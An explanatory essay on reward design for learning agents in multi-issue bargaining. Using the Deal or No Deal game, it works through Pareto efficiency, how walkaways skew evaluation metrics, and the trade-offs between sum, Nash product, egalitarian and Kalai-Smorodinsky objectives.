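# Reward functions for cooperative, Pareto-efficient bargaining between learning agents

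## Bargaining games, Pareto efficiency and how agreements are scored

In bargaining, parties with partly conflicting interests look for an agreement that each prefers to no agreement. Economists have studied it mathematically since John Nash's "The Bargaining Problem" of 1950. For decades computer scientists have also built programs, called agents, to bargain on someone's behalf over prices, delivery terms or the division of goods. Many early agents followed handwritten rules. Other agents learn by bargaining thousands of times, receiving a number after each attempt and shifting their behaviour towards whatever raised the number.

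A bargaining agent's reward could be the points it won for its own side, the points both sides won together, a score for how evenly the points were split, or a bonus for Pareto-efficient deals. *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) describes negotiation as both collaborative and competitive, which makes the choice difficult. Both parties gain by finding a good deal, but one gains at the other's expense when they divide it. An agent that learns only to increase its own share may ruin the deal, and it is not clear that a reward counting both sides' points would prevent this.

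### A game with books, hats and balls

The simplest bargaining problem has one issue to settle. In Chang's example, two players must split a pie. Whatever one gains, the other loses, and there is little to discover while bargaining. Multi-issue bargaining is more interesting because the parties can care about different things. If a buyer cares mostly about the price and a seller mostly about the delivery date, each can concede on the issue it cares less about, and both end up better off than if they had split the difference on both.

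The *utility* of an agreement is what it is worth to one party, here always in points. In most of this research utility is additive: for each kind of item, a party multiplies the number it gets by the value it puts on one, then adds up the results. Utilities are usually *private*, so each party knows only its own values and must guess the other's from what the other asks for. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. A *walkaway* is a negotiation that ends without one, whether someone leaves or time runs out.

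*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes a negotiation between two trained programs, Alice and Bob, which will serve as the running example. They must divide two books, one hat and three balls. Alice values each book at 1 point, the hat at 2 and each ball at 2. Bob values each book at 0, the hat at 7 and each ball at 1. Each would get 10 points from the whole pool, and each gets 0 if the negotiation ends in a walkaway.

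Alice opens by asking for the balls, the hat and a book, which would give her 9 points and Bob none. Bob offers her the balls and one book, which would give her 7 points and leave him with the hat, for 7 points of his own. Alice asks for the balls and the hat instead, and Bob accepts. Alice scores 8 and Bob scores 0, because the two books he is left with are worth nothing to him.

Compared with the offer on the table, Alice gained one point and Bob lost seven. The deal is also Pareto inefficient, because Bob could have scored seven more points without Alice losing any. If Alice gave Bob the hat in exchange for the two books, she would lose 2 points and gain 2, leaving her with 8, while Bob would go from 0 to 7.

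### Efficiency and the total are different things

An agreement is *Pareto-efficient* when no other possible agreement gives one party more without giving the other less. In symbols, an agreement worth (a, b) to the two parties is efficient if no other possible agreement is worth (a′, b′) with a′ ≥ a and b′ ≥ b and at least one strictly greater. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of all efficient agreements.

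The frontier in this example can be found by hand. Alice can receive 0, 1 or 2 books, 0 or 1 hats, and 0 to 3 balls, which makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 allocations. Books are worth nothing to Bob, so every efficient agreement gives both to Alice. Each ball is worth 2 points to Alice and 1 to Bob. If Bob gets the hat, the possible scores are (8, 7), (6, 8), (4, 9) and (2, 10), with Alice's points first. If Alice gets the hat, they are (10, 0), (8, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 3). The last three are inefficient because (8, 7) gives Bob more and Alice at least as much. So five of the 24 allocations are efficient. The table lists them alongside Bob's offer and the deal the two programs made.

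| Alice receives | Bob receives | Alice | Bob | Total | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | yes |
| 2 books, 3 balls | hat | 8 | 7 | 15 | yes |
| 2 books, 2 balls | hat, 1 ball | 6 | 8 | 14 | yes |
| 2 books, 1 ball | hat, 2 balls | 4 | 9 | 13 | yes |
| 2 books | hat, 3 balls | 2 | 10 | 12 | yes |
| 1 book, 3 balls (Bob's offer) | hat, 1 book | 7 | 7 | 14 | no |
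| hat, 3 balls (the recorded deal) | 2 books | 8 | 0 | 8 | no |

The fifth column is the *joint utility*, the sum of the two parties' utilities. An efficient deal can have a lower joint utility than an inefficient one. Giving Alice everything is efficient, because any change would leave her worse off, but the joint utility is only 10. Bob's offer of (7, 7) has a joint utility of 14 but is inefficient, because his one book could go to Alice without leaving him worse off.

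An agreement with the highest possible total must be efficient, because if another agreement gave one party more and the other no less, its total would be higher still. But an efficient agreement can have a total far below the highest possible, and efficiency places no limit on how lopsided a deal may be. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) takes a higher share of efficient deals to indicate "more equitable and compromising negotiations", although an efficient deal can leave one partner with nothing.

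Joint utility assumes that one of Alice's points is worth the same as one of Bob's. The example stipulates this by making the whole pool worth 10 to each. The sum is only one *welfare function*, or rule for scoring an outcome from both parties' utilities. Others use the product or the smaller of the two.

### Deal or No Deal

The game that Alice and Bob play comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology. They wanted a task in which people with different goals had to reach a decision by talking, but a computer could still check the result. Each scenario has a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. The item values are random within three constraints: the pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both. The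 last constraint means that the players can't both score 10.

The players chat in ordinary English. When one signals a deal, both separately enter what they think they agreed to, and both score 0 if the entries conflict. After ten turns they may also walk away, which again scores 0. No item has a negative value, so no deal can give a player fewer points than walking away.

Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 15 cents a dialogue to play, with a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score, and collected 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. About 80% ended in agreement, the average score was 6.0, and 76.9% of the agreements were efficient. In the rest, one player could have scored more without the other scoring less. The efficiency figure is a limited benchmark of human skill. Kwon and colleagues point out that crowdworkers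 have a reason to prefer short, easy negotiations, and that anonymous strangers who will never meet again are an unusual sample of bargainers.

Researchers still use the task, though with larger models than the small networks its inventors trained. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses one version for language models. Its prompts give each model its own item values, state that the other side's values are different and unknown, and instruct the model to maximise its total points. A deal closes only when one side makes a formal proposal and the other formally accepts it; an informal "I agree" does not count. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on the original scenarios, which Lewis and colleagues published in 2017.

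### Imitate, then reinforce

Lewis and colleagues also supplied the standard way of training an agent for this game. It has two stages.

The first stage is *imitation learning*, training a model to reproduce recorded behaviour. Each human dialogue becomes two training examples, one from each player's side. The model is built from small recurrent neural networks that read and write one word at a time. Given the item counts and one player's values, it learns to predict each next word of the conversation and then the final division of the items. The training objective does not include points, so a model that predicted human dialogue perfectly would bargain about as well as the people in the data. Lewis and colleagues found their imitation model too willing to compromise.

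The second stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that preceded a good score. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule (here, all the settings of a neural network) that determines its next action from what it knows so far. Training aims to maximise a number called the *reward*, which may equal the utility of the party the agent bargains for or be something else the designer hopes will work better. Lewis and colleagues used an *own-gain reward*, which was simply the agent's own score in the game.

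This stage used two copies of the imitation model. Copy A kept learning, while copy B stayed frozen and stood in for a human partner. Researchers call this *self-play* because the agent practises against a copy of itself, although here B becomes less like A as A learns. B was frozen because, when both copies learned, their language drifted away from English.

After each practice conversation the algorithm gives credit to every word that A produced. In the notation of Kwon and colleagues, who use the same scheme, the credit for the contribution at step t is

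R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

where r is A's score in that conversation, μ is the running average of its past scores, T is the length of the conversation and γ is a number slightly below 1, which Lewis and colleagues set to 0.95. Suppose A has been averaging 5.5 points and, like Alice, closes a deal for 8. The last word gets a credit of 2.5, and a word twenty steps earlier gets 2.5 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.9. The algorithm (its name is REINFORCE) then changes the network so that all of these words become a little more probable in similar circumstances. After a walkaway the bracket is −5.5, and the same words become less probable.

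The formula doesn't include Bob's score, so A gets the same update whether Bob scores 0, as in the recorded deal, or the 7 he could have had without lowering Alice's score. Bob affects A's training only by refusing. If Bob is frozen and seldom refuses, A learns very little about the consequences of asking for too much.

Lewis and colleagues added a round of imitation after every four reinforcement updates to keep A's English recognisable. They also tried a planning method called *rollouts*, in which the agent drafts ten candidate messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the one with the best average result. Rollouts need no further training, so they can be used with either the imitation model or the reinforced one.

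### Measures, and what each leaves out

Suppose, then, that one has trained an agent and let it bargain a few hundred times. How well did it do?

The *agreement rate* is the share of negotiations that end in a deal, and it depends on how each paper records deals. Lewis and colleagues count a negotiation as failed if the two players agree in conversation but then enter different divisions. When Chawla and colleagues tested agents against human players, the two entries differed in nearly 30% of cases, mostly because of mistakes by the person or the program. They reviewed these cases by hand, restored the deal that the players had evidently made, and discarded the few they could not resolve. This was surely sensible, but it means that the two papers' agreement rates are not directly comparable. In training, Chawla and colleagues also counted any conversation that reached 20 utterances as a walkaway.

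A higher agreement rate is also not always better. In Deal or No Deal, any deal is worth at least as much as no deal, so agreeing can't hurt. But in *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a price negotiation, the seller's minimum is sometimes above the buyer's maximum. Any agreement then means that at least one side has accepted a price beyond its limit, and the benchmark counts it as a mistake. The paper also found that nearly all of the strongest language models close the deals that can be closed but differ in how much they gain from them, so an agreement rate near 100% no longer distinguishes these models.

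The next measure, the *efficient share*, is the percentage of outcomes on the Pareto frontier. Each outcome either passes or fails, so Bob's offer of (7, 7), which is inefficient by one misplaced book, counts the same as a far worse deal, while (10, 0) passes. The *distance to the frontier* measures how inefficient an outcome is. It is the distance from the outcome to the nearest efficient point on a graph with one party's utility on each axis. Chang averages this distance over outcomes, and *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) lists it and joint utility among the usual measures of success in automated negotiation. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) also includes both measures.

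Distance to the frontier can also make a wasteful deal look nearly efficient. The measure seems right for Bob's offer, which lies 1 point from (8, 7). But the recorded deal, (8, 0), wasted seven of Bob's points and still lies only 2 points from the frontier, because the nearest efficient outcome is the one in which Alice takes everything.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) uses the name "Pareto gap" for the fraction of the highest achievable total utility that a deal fails to capture. This measure is useful, but its name is misleading because it measures joint utility, not Pareto efficiency. It gives the recorded deal a gap of 7/15, or 47%, which reflects how much utility that deal wastes. But it also gives (10, 0) a gap of a third, even though that deal is Pareto-efficient.

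*Joint points* are the average combined score over a set of negotiations. Chawla and colleagues report them both with walkaways counted as 0 and with walkaways left out. *PieArena* (2026) scores the "total pie" as the parties' joint gain over their outside options, the alternatives they fall back on if talks fail, and counts no deal as 0. Kwon and colleagues add the share of negotiations that reach the highest joint score, which only (8, 7) does in the example. They also add *advantage*, the agent's own score minus its partner's. Advantage can mislead too, because a walkaway contributes a difference of 0. An agent heading for (4, 9), a difference of -5, can therefore improve its advantage by walking away.

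### How a failure to agree disappears from the score

Counting walkaways or leaving them out can change which of two agents scores higher. In a hypothetical comparison, two agents each play Alice's side of the example 100 times. The stubborn agent insists on both books and all the balls. Forty partners accept, for (8, 7) each time, and sixty walk away. The pliant agent closes 95 deals, 60 at (6, 8) and 35 at (7, 7), and the other five games end without a deal.

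| | Stubborn | Pliant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 40% | 95% |
| Efficient share of agreements | 100% | 63% |
| Efficient share of all negotiations | 40% | 60% |
| Own points per agreement | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Own points per negotiation | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Joint points per agreement | 15.0 | 14.0 |
| Joint points per negotiation | 6.0 | 13.3 |

The stubborn agent wins on every measure that covers only agreements, so it looks greedy, efficient and good for its partners. It loses on every measure once walkaways are included, even on its own points. Zhang and colleagues write out the arithmetic. When disagreement is worth 0, expected utility equals the probability of agreement multiplied by the average utility given agreement. A measure that covers only agreements reports that average but leaves out the probability of agreement.

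The full count, which includes walkaways, is preferable in this game because a walkaway is itself an inefficient outcome. It gives both parties 0, and there is always some division that leaves one of them better off and neither worse off. Leaving walkaways out when calculating the efficient share would exclude the agents' least efficient outcomes.

Real agents show the same reversal. Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of their model against people and reported the share of agreements that were Pareto-efficient. Multiplying that share by the agreement rate gives the share of all negotiations that ended in an efficient agreement. Adding the two players' scores gives their joint points, both over agreements only and over all negotiations.

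| Model, against people | Agreement rate | Efficient, of agreements | Efficient, of all | Joint points per agreement | Joint points per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 66.2% | 51% | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Reinforced | 67.3% | 69.1% | 47% | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Imitation with rollouts | 72.1% | 78.3% | 56% | 14.5 | 10.6 |
| Reinforced with rollouts | 57.2% | 82.4% | 47% | 15.1 | 8.8 |

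The reinforced model with rollouts has the most efficient deals in the table and the highest joint points per agreement. It also has the lowest joint points per negotiation, because more than two in five of its negotiations with people ended without agreement. The model itself scored 8.0 points per agreement, against 6.2 for the imitation model, but 4.6 points per negotiation, against 4.7. Lewis and colleagues published the scores both ways, and reported that people often took 0 points rather than give in to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand.

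Utilities reported in recent work on language models also need to be read together with agreement rates. Wang and colleagues average utility only over negotiations that reach agreement, and report the agreement rate separately. One of their 4-billion-parameter models, trained against a fixed partner, averaged 0.580 when it bargained with a copy of itself, but reached agreement in only 17.9% of negotiations. A model of the same size, trained together with a changing partner, averaged 0.337 in the same test but reached agreement in 64.4%. Multiplying average utility by agreement rate gives about 0.10 for the first model and 0.22 for the second, so the second does about twice as well when failed negotiations count as zero.

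An agent's average score over all negotiations also depends on its partner. Against the frozen imitation model, the model trained with reinforcement learning and using rollouts reached agreement 94.4% of the time and averaged 8.3 points over all negotiations. Against people, the same model with the same settings reached agreement 57.2% of the time and averaged 4.6 points. Because a score with one partner can be a poor guide to the score with another, researchers distinguish tests in self-play from tests in *cross-play*, which pair agents that learned separately.

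## Which joint objective to maximise: sum, product or minimum

An agent meant to serve both parties needs a single number to maximise, so its designer must decide how to combine their two utilities. Adding them is the obvious way. Economists have proposed several others, which they compare using *axioms*, conditions that a reasonable bargaining rule ought to meet.

An agreement gives Alice utility a and Bob utility b, and their disagreement points are d_A and d_B. A party's *gain* is its utility from the agreement minus its disagreement point, which is a − d_A for Alice and b − d_B for Bob. In Deal or No Deal, both disagreement points are 0, so a party's gain is the number of points it scores.

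### Four rules

The *utilitarian* rule maximises the sum, a + b. The agreement with the highest sum is always efficient, and the rule treats the two parties alike. But it doesn't depend on the disagreement points, so it can select a deal that one party would refuse. Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that economists don't usually count it as a bargaining solution for this reason. If Bob had an outside offer worth 7.5 points, the sum would still be highest at (8, 7), but Bob would do better to take the outside offer.

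The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the gains, (a − d_A)(b − d_B), among agreements that leave neither party below its disagreement point. With Bob's outside offer on the table, the product is highest at (4, 9), where it is 4 × 1.5 = 6. Nash proved that, if the parties may also agree to lotteries between deals, only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the agreement is Pareto-efficient.
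- Symmetry: swapping the labels of the two parties makes no difference.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement, provided that its disagreement point changes in the same way.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the rule did not select does not change the one it did.

Another argument for the product doesn't depend on fairness. If two self-interested parties take turns making offers, the deal they reach approaches the Nash solution, which maximises the product, as both become more patient.

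The *egalitarian* rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, min(a − d_A, b − d_B). It has the attractive property that adding new possible agreements can never lower the gain of whoever is worse off. However, it does not always rule out inefficient agreements. In the Alice and Bob example, the smaller gain is 7 both at (8, 7) and at Bob's inefficient offer of (7, 7). Economists usually break such ties in favour of the agreement that gives the better-off party more. An agent whose reward is only the minimum has no incentive to do so, and may leave the misplaced book where it is.

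The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* measures each party's gain as a fraction of the largest gain that any agreement could give it. Writing a* and b* for the parties' best possible utilities, it is the efficient agreement at which

(a − d_A) / (a* − d_A) = (b − d_B) / (b* − d_B)

Alice and Bob could each get at most 10, and none of their five efficient agreements gives them equal fractions of that maximum. One option is to maximise the smaller fraction, which selects (8, 7) and gives Alice 80% and Bob 70%. The other is to let them randomise. If they choose (8, 7) two times in three and (6, 8) one time in three, each gets an average of 7⅓.

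The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. It replaces independence with monotonicity, which means that if more agreements become possible while each party's best outcome stays the same, neither party ends up worse off. A small change to the example makes it choose a different agreement from Nash's rule. Suppose agreements can give Alice at most 8 points. This removes only two of the 24 allocations, both of which leave Bob with nothing. The product is still highest at (8, 7). But Alice's best outcome is now 8, so (8, 7) gives her 100% of it and Bob 70% of his, while (6, 8) gives them 75% and 80%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution therefore moves to (6, 8).

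On Nash's view, two deals that nobody was going to make should not affect the outcome. A defender of Kalai and Smorodinsky can reply that Alice's claim includes what she might have had. Baumann points out that two parties may fail to cooperate because they disagree about this, even when each can see all of the other's payoffs.

### A change of units

In the original example, all four rules select (8, 7) once the egalitarian tie is broken. Multiplying Alice's values by four makes a book worth 4 points to her and the hat and each ball worth 8, but doesn't change her preferences. She still ranks the 24 allocations in the same order and would accept the same gambles between them. The five efficient agreements are now worth (40, 0), (32, 7), (24, 8), (16, 9) and (8, 10). The table shows the agreement each rule selects, always in the original points, with its score in brackets.

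| Rule | Original values | Alice's values × 4 | Needs comparable utilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (8, 7) (15) | (10, 0) (40) | yes |
| Nash product | (8, 7) (56) | (8, 7) (224) | no |
| Minimum | (8, 7) (7) | (4, 9) (9) | yes |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (8, 7) (70%) | (8, 7) (70%) | no |

Maximising the sum now gives Alice everything, because that deal totals 40 and the next best totals 39. Maximising the minimum shifts the outcome towards Bob, because Alice's inflated scores make him the worse-off party in most deals. The product is four times larger for every agreement, so their order doesn't change, and neither do the fractions in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

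A designer who uses the sum or the minimum therefore has to decide how much one of Alice's points is worth in Bob's points. In this example, maximising the sum still selects (8, 7) as long as one of her points is worth between 0.5 and 3.5 of his. Real negotiations have no convention like the 10-point pool. Someone who adds a buyer's savings in dollars to a seller's satisfaction on a 100-point scale has chosen an exchange rate, perhaps without noticing. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 also sets an exchange rate, because it assumes that the two parties' best outcomes are equally valuable.

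Maximising the product doesn't require an exchange rate between the parties' utilities, but it needs a disagreement point for each party, which can be hard to establish. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) observes that a party has an incentive to exaggerate how good its alternative to a deal is, because a better alternative entitles it to more.

Asking only for Pareto efficiency, instead of choosing among the sum, product and minimum, gives the designer too weak an objective. All five efficient agreements meet it equally well, so something else, such as the starting point of training or the stubbornness of one agent, will determine the split. Efficiency is still a reasonable test. Baumann recommends convergence to a Pareto-efficient outcome as a key test of learning algorithms in settings of mixed interests, partly because the standard is weak enough to be realistic.

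### Averaging over many negotiations

Reinforcement learning maximises an average over many negotiations, which complicates the choice of objective. This is not a problem for the sum, because adding the parties' points in each negotiation and then averaging gives the same number as averaging each party's points and then adding.

The product depends on whether scores are averaged before or after they are multiplied. Suppose two agents alternate between giving the whole pool to Alice and giving it to Bob. Each party averages 5 points, so the product of the averages is 25. But one party gets 0 in every negotiation, so the average of the products is 0. The minimum has the same problem, because the minimum of the averages is 5 but the average of the minimums is 0.

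Maximising the product of payoffs in each negotiation can teach an agent different behaviour from maximising the product of average payoffs. In a game with only three possible agreements, worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), an agent rewarded with the product in each negotiation will learn to agree on (4, 4), which scores 16 while the others score 0. An agent that maximises the product of the averages will learn to alternate between the extremes, because each party then averages 5 and the product is 25. Alternating may be a good arrangement if the same two parties meet every week, but if each negotiation involves new people, half of them get nothing.

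The two versions also penalise walkaways differently. If every negotiation ends at (8, 7), the average product and the product of the averages are both 56. If half end in a walkaway worth (0, 0) instead, the average product falls to 28, while the product of the averages falls to 4 × 3.5 = 14. Maximising the product of the averages therefore gives an agent a stronger incentive to close deals.

The product in each negotiation is easy to use in training. When the disagreement points are 0, the designer replaces r, the agent's score in the credit formula of Lewis and colleagues, with a × b. The product of the averages takes more work, because no single negotiation reveals it. Let J_A and J_B be the average points of Alice and Bob under the agent's current policy. By the product rule of calculus, the direction in which to change the policy is

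∇(J_A × J_B) = J_B ∇J_A + J_A ∇J_B

so the agent can use J_B × a + J_A × b as its reward, provided it keeps re-estimating the two averages as it learns. This is a weighted sum whose weights move during training. If Alice is averaging 8 points and Bob 2, an extra point for Bob adds 8 to the reward and an extra point for Alice adds only 2.

Maximising a weighted sum, w_A × a + w_B × b, with weights fixed in advance can't always produce the desired deal, however the weights are chosen. In the game with three agreements, (4, 4) is efficient, but no weights lead to it. If the weights add up to 1, (4, 4) always scores 4, while at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more.

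Weighted sums can reach every efficient point only if the set of achievable payoffs is *convex*, meaning that every point on a straight line between two achievable payoffs is also achievable. Randomising makes the set of average payoffs convex. Critch assumes that an agent can draw a random number before it starts and use it to choose between two policies for the whole run, and proves that every efficient policy then maximises some weighted sum. In the game with three agreements, weighted sums still can't reach (4, 4), but (4, 4) is no longer efficient because a coin flip between the other two agreements gives each party 5 on average.

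Even then, the weights may not determine a single deal. If each of Alice's points counts for half of one of Bob's, the weighted total is 11 at (8, 7), (6, 8), (4, 9) and (2, 10). Critch lists this as a limitation of his result. Weights can select a whole flat stretch of the frontier, part of which may lie below somebody's disagreement point. He suggests altering the utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves.

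Ties matter more when two agents learn independently than when a central planner can pick any of the four deals. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating a game with a shared payoff as one decision problem preserves the best achievable value but loses information about which of several best joint actions each agent will select. Two agents that share a reward can still aim at different deals, and agents whose designers chose different welfare functions have even less reason to agree.

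### When the parties disagree about the facts

Fixed weights have another defect when the parties hold different beliefs. Critch considers a machine that acts for two *principals*, who own it jointly and must agree on its policy before switching it on.

In his example the machine is a robot that will divide a cake. Each principal values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. One principal, R, is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and the other, G, is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives R the whole cake when the cake looks red and G the whole cake when it looks green, R expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does G. Both prefer this policy because it is in effect a bet that each expects to win.

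No fixed weights produce the bet. If the weight on R's utility is below 1/3, the robot gives the cake to G. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives the cake to R. The colour doesn't affect the decision in any of these ranges. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Critch shows that one principal would still expect no more than 20.

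His theorem states what an efficient policy must do instead. At each step the machine maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, working out each expectation from that principal's own beliefs, and the weights are proportional to

w_R × P_R(observations so far) and w_G × P_G(observations so far)

Here w_R and w_G are the weights the principals agreed on at the start, and P_R is the probability, under R's beliefs, of what the machine has since observed, given its actions. P_G is the same for G. If the starting weights are equal and the cake looks red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or nine to one. With these weights, giving the cake to R scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to G scores 3.

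The proof uses an imaginary problem that begins with a hidden coin toss. With probability w_R, the coin lands on R's side, in which case the world is as R believes and only R's utility counts. Otherwise, the world is as G believes and only G's utility counts. A policy's expected utility in this problem equals the weighted sum of what the two principals expect from it in the real one, so the best policy for one problem is best for the other. In the imaginary problem, a good decision-maker would use its observations to update the probability that the coin landed on each side, and these probabilities are the shifting weights.

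If the principals have the same beliefs, they agree on the probability of every observation, so the weights never change. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers this case and supports maximising a fixed weighted sum.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind and tested it in a grid world. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the odds in favour of the first principal by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successful moves, the odds had risen about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail,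 the agent's first move failed, and the first principal's weight fell to zero because that principal had believed failure was impossible.

The policy is efficient only in advance, by each principal's own beliefs, so the loser may want to call off the bet. Once the cake has turned out red, G gets nothing, when an even split would have given him 20. Desai and colleagues raise this problem, and ran 100 simulations from each point to estimate what the losing principal would expect there. In the world of reliable moves, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. An efficient agreement like this therefore seems to need some way of binding the parties. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them, which Critch concedes is unrealistic when one has seen evidence that the other has not.

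This matters little in Deal or No Deal, where each player knows what every item is worth to it and there is no uncertain event to bet on. In deals whose value depends on uncertain events, such as a supply contract between firms with different demand forecasts, a joint reward with fixed weights would miss some of the available gains.

### The Nash solution as a training target

The product doesn't depend on units, so it is a natural target for a learning system. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) trained a *diffusion model* to propose a pair of utilities for two negotiators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible answer remains. For each party, this one takes as input a disagreement point, a budget and a weight for the party's priorities.

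Without guidance, such a model imitates the outcomes in its training data. The researchers therefore added guidance to the last 25% to 40% of the steps. At each of these steps, the system calculates how a small change to the proposed utilities would affect a penalty, then shifts them to reduce it. The penalty falls as the sum of the logarithms of the two gains rises, which is equivalent to their product rising. It grows if either party is near or below its disagreement point, or if the proposal lies beyond an assumed frontier.

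They tested the model on artificial bargaining problems and on two datasets of human negotiations, Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo. In CaSiNo, people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The table shows the product of gains as a percentage of the highest possible product.

| Method | Artificial problems | CaSiNo | Deal or No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that predicts recorded outcomes | 40.10% | 0.03% | 61.83% |
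| Diffusion without guidance | 24.29% | 5.64% | 67.47% |
| Guidance at every step | 59.29% | 45.66% | 88.12% |
| Guidance in the late steps only | 99.45% | 54.24% | 88.67% |

Guidance clearly raises the product. Correcting the answer only once, after the model had finished, had little effect on CaSiNo (5.90%), so gradual steering seems to matter.

But the figures for human data are much weaker evidence than they look. The model outputs two utilities rather than a division of items, and those utilities may not correspond to any possible division. Singh and colleagues also assume that the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 1, with each party's utility running from 0 to 1. On that scale, Alice and Bob's best deal is (0.8, 0.7), which is about 1.06 from the origin and therefore outside the circle, so the system would treat it as impossible. The highest product on the quarter circle is 0.5,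 at about (0.71, 0.71), whereas Alice and Bob's deal has a product of 0.56.

The reported scores appear to use the same assumption. On Deal or No Deal the guided model's average product was 0.443, which the paper reports as 88.67% of the maximum, implying a maximum of 0.5. This is the highest product on the quarter circle when disagreement is worth 0, and it doesn't depend on the values of the books, hats and balls. The researchers also chose their guidance settings by comparing scores on the test data, which tends to inflate the result, and the model needs both parties' disagreement points and priorities as input. The experiment therefore shows that guidance can steer a generator towards a high product of gains on a known frontier, but not that agents with private values can reach the Nash solution by bargaining.

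### Bargaining without numerical utilities

Scale invariance means only that the Nash solution stays the same when a party's utilities are multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added. Other changes can move the solution even if they preserve the party's ranking of every deal. If Alice's satisfaction were the cube root of her points, she would rank the 24 allocations the same way, but the product would be highest at (6, 8). This matters when the utilities come from a model fitted to someone's choices, because those choices may reveal little more than the ranking.

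*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two parties choosing a point x between 0 and 1. One wants x to be 0 and has a cost of x². The other wants it to be 1 and has a cost of (x − 1)². Disagreement costs each of them 1. By symmetry, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both at ½. If the first party's cost is squared to x⁴, that party still prefers smaller values of x, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62.

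Their alternative uses only the direction in which each party would most like to move. A mediator starts from some proposal and repeatedly updates it:

new x = x + α × Σ (distance from x to party i's favourite outcome) × (party i's preferred direction)

where α is a small step size and the sum runs over the parties. In the example, one party pulls towards 0 with strength x and the other pulls towards 1 with strength 1 − x. The pulls balance at ½, and squaring a cost changes neither the directions nor the distances. The distances are essential. If every party pulled with equal strength, the two pulls would cancel everywhere between 0 and 1, and the mediator would stop wherever it happened to start.

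Gupta and colleagues prove that no method limited to these directions can find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in every problem. The two versions of the example show why, since they have identical directions but different solutions. Gupta and colleagues also prove that their own procedure converges to efficient outcomes when each party's costs are smooth and curve upwards strongly enough. The mediator can estimate the directions without seeing any utilities, by asking each party whether it prefers a proposed change.

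In one simulation, ten agents chose positions on a plane. Transforming the costs of half of them, without changing their rankings, shifted the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes heavily towards that half, while the direction-based outcome stayed balanced. In another, a mediator divided an investment fund for ten investors using only comparisons. Even with very few questions at each step, the typical result was closer to the intended solution than the starting portfolio was. This is a modest standard, but accuracy improved with more questions.

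The method still compares the parties, but by distance instead of utility. In a negotiation over price and delivery date, someone must decide how many dollars equal the distance of one day, and that choice can change the deal. The update also contains no disagreement points, so it can settle on an outcome that one party would refuse. Finally, it needs a continuous range of proposals, which Alice and Bob don't have because one of them must take the single hat whole.

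## Adding the partner's payoff to an agent's reward

The simplest way to make a learning agent pursue a joint objective is to count its partner's points in its own reward. If Alice scores a and Bob scores b, Alice's reward can be

(1 − w) × a + w × b

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on her partner. Bob's reward has the same form with a and b exchanged. At w = 0 this is the own-gain reward. At w = 1/2 both agents receive half the joint utility, and since halving a reward doesn't change which deal maximises it, they might as well receive the sum. This is a *common reward*, a single number that both agents try to raise. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, call w an agent's level of prosociality. An agent with w = 1, which ignores its own points, is in their terms selfless.

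### How much weight Alice and Bob need

Even a tiny weight on the partner's payoff removes some waste. If Alice is rewarded only for her own gain, she is indifferent between the recorded deal, (8, 0), and (8, 7), but with any weight above zero she prefers (8, 7). The weight also gives Bob a reason to give up the spare book in his offer of (7, 7).

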